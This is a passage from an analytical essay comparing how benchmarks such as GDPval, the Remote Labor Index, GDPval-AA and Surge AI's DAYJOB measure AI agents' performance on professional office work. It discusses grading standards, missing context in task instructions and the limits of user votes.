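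In GDPval's first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's on 47.6% of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025, a result examined in Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025). The same model matched professionals on only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects, though both scores count ties as successes.

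Blinding may explain a little of this difference. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index apparently know which work is the professional's, which may make them stricter with the agent's. But to lower a 70.9% score to 2.5%, they would have to reject about 96% of the work that blinded experts accept. Graders would also mark an agent down for missing files and misshapen models whether or not they knew who had done the work.

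The standards differ too. A win on GDPval means the expert preferred the model's version, but both versions might still need corrections before anyone could use them. The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept the work. Most importantly, GDPval's tasks largely involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can make mostly through text and code, and few of them resemble modelling a ring or animating an advertisement.

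The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1's win rate in GDPval as 48% on slides, 45% on spreadsheets and 14% on plain text. One possible reason for the gap is that polished layouts impressed the graders, since Claude's work stood out for its appearance while GPT-5 was better at accuracy and following instructions. But the tasks and human competitors also differed by file type, so layout may have had little to do with it.

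For newer models, the main results come from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the test, in which a model judges pairs of deliverables from different models. It turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. If one model is rated *d* points above another, its expected win rate against the other is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 150 points implies a win rate of about 70%, which is how Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) interprets Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Fable 5.2 has 1,830, so it should win about 45% of its comparisons with Opus 5.5. Each rating has a margin of about 25 points, so the order at the top could easily change.

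These ratings compare current models only with each other, so they don't show how often the models match a professional. A model used as a grader, like the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, may rank other models well and still greatly overrate their work.

### What the instructions leave out

Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* concluded from the first GDPval results that AI could already handle separate, well-defined projects when given all the context it needs. In an ordinary job, an employee may have to produce that context by working out what the manager wants, finding the relevant files, choosing between conflicting ones and asking about whatever is missing. A GDPval task's author does much of this work before the model receives the task.

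In the invoice task, the agent only has to read a total and enter it if the user attaches the corrected invoice and specifies the October row. But if the user just asks for the budget to be brought up to date, the agent has to discover that there are two invoices before it can choose between them.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a test of tax work that includes this missing part, with 50 sets of records containing 1,789 files. In one case, a client named Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Under the usual rules, she can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify, but not that she would lose the exclusion around the end of August 2027, a deadline she could miss if the sale fell through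 and she had to start again.

The agent had answered the question Anna asked, and some graders would give it full marks. A good accountant would probably have mentioned the deadline, because a client can't ask about a rule she doesn't know exists. Surge AI sells training data and evaluations to AI companies, which gives it a reason to emphasise such gaps, but readers can easily recognise the omission without relying on the company's scores.

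Models can handle long tasks when the rules are clear. Epoch AI also had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy card game in which the agent has to click on the right things and make a long series of decisions without help. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The game shows which moves are legal and who has won, but the same model had no such feedback to show that its pilot experiment was faulty.

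Clear instructions aren't always enough, either. The client who wanted a new ring supplied a reference photo and a table of specifications, and Fable 5 still didn't produce a professional design. Epoch AI's tasks mainly exposed weak judgement, while the ring and the bathroom also required skill with shapes and specialised software. Better instructions would probably help more with tasks like Epoch AI's than with tasks like the other two.

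### Whose work is in the test

The results also depend on where the tasks come from. GDPval draws its tasks from the highest-earning, mostly digital occupations in each sector. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do, so it has far more design and media work. Epoch AI's tasks come from a small staff of researchers, designers and programmers. An average score on any of these collections would be a poor estimate of the share of all office work that AI can do.

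In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because the most expensive models will matter mainly in fields where better answers are worth the price. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 such fields, including chip design, biology and law. This choice of fields is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy a leading model, but it makes the test less useful for estimating how AI will affect a typical office, since it deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate.

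Even a broad collection of tasks can leave out much of what makes a job hard. According to a listing on Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that progress on tests of "economic value" will accompany gains in practical usefulness, but that the tasks in these tests are too self-contained to indicate full automation. A model could do every separate task in an occupation well and still need someone to decide which one to do next.

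### Votes and daily use

Live use avoids some of these problems because people bring their own tasks, including the unclear requests and odd files that test designers tend to remove. LMArena, a site best known for ranking chatbots by users' votes, also ranks agents. Improvado, a marketing software company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* that Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in September 2026, but that its margin of error overlapped with its rivals'. The ranking therefore doesn't establish which agent was better, and even a clear lead wouldn't show how often an agent finished its work.

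User feedback can show which results people prefer and which faults annoy them, but it is much less reliable for faults they don't notice. A user might well have preferred GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom picture to an accurate but plainer one, and Anna would have had no reason to complain about her tax advice until the deadline passed. People also learn what an agent is bad at and stop asking for it, so satisfaction can rise even if the agent hasn't improved.

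In his review *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers. In one attempt, it produced a video he considered about as good as a human expert's work. He found that the model was often at an expert's level but still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that these gaps were no longer simple errors.

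Mollick's request was even more open than Epoch AI's tasks, but it was easier in one respect, because any impressive result would do and the model could choose something it was good at. A designer at Epoch AI has to explain particular data in a particular style, and may have to meet unwritten expectations. An open request is hard mainly when the person making it would accept only a narrow range of results.

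The work people hand over to an agent is often better evidence than their ratings of it. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their study because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates making such charts in its daily work. Adding one perfect score to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average only to about 68%. But if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once a model can do them, the remaining scores could stay low for years while its staff hand over more of their work.
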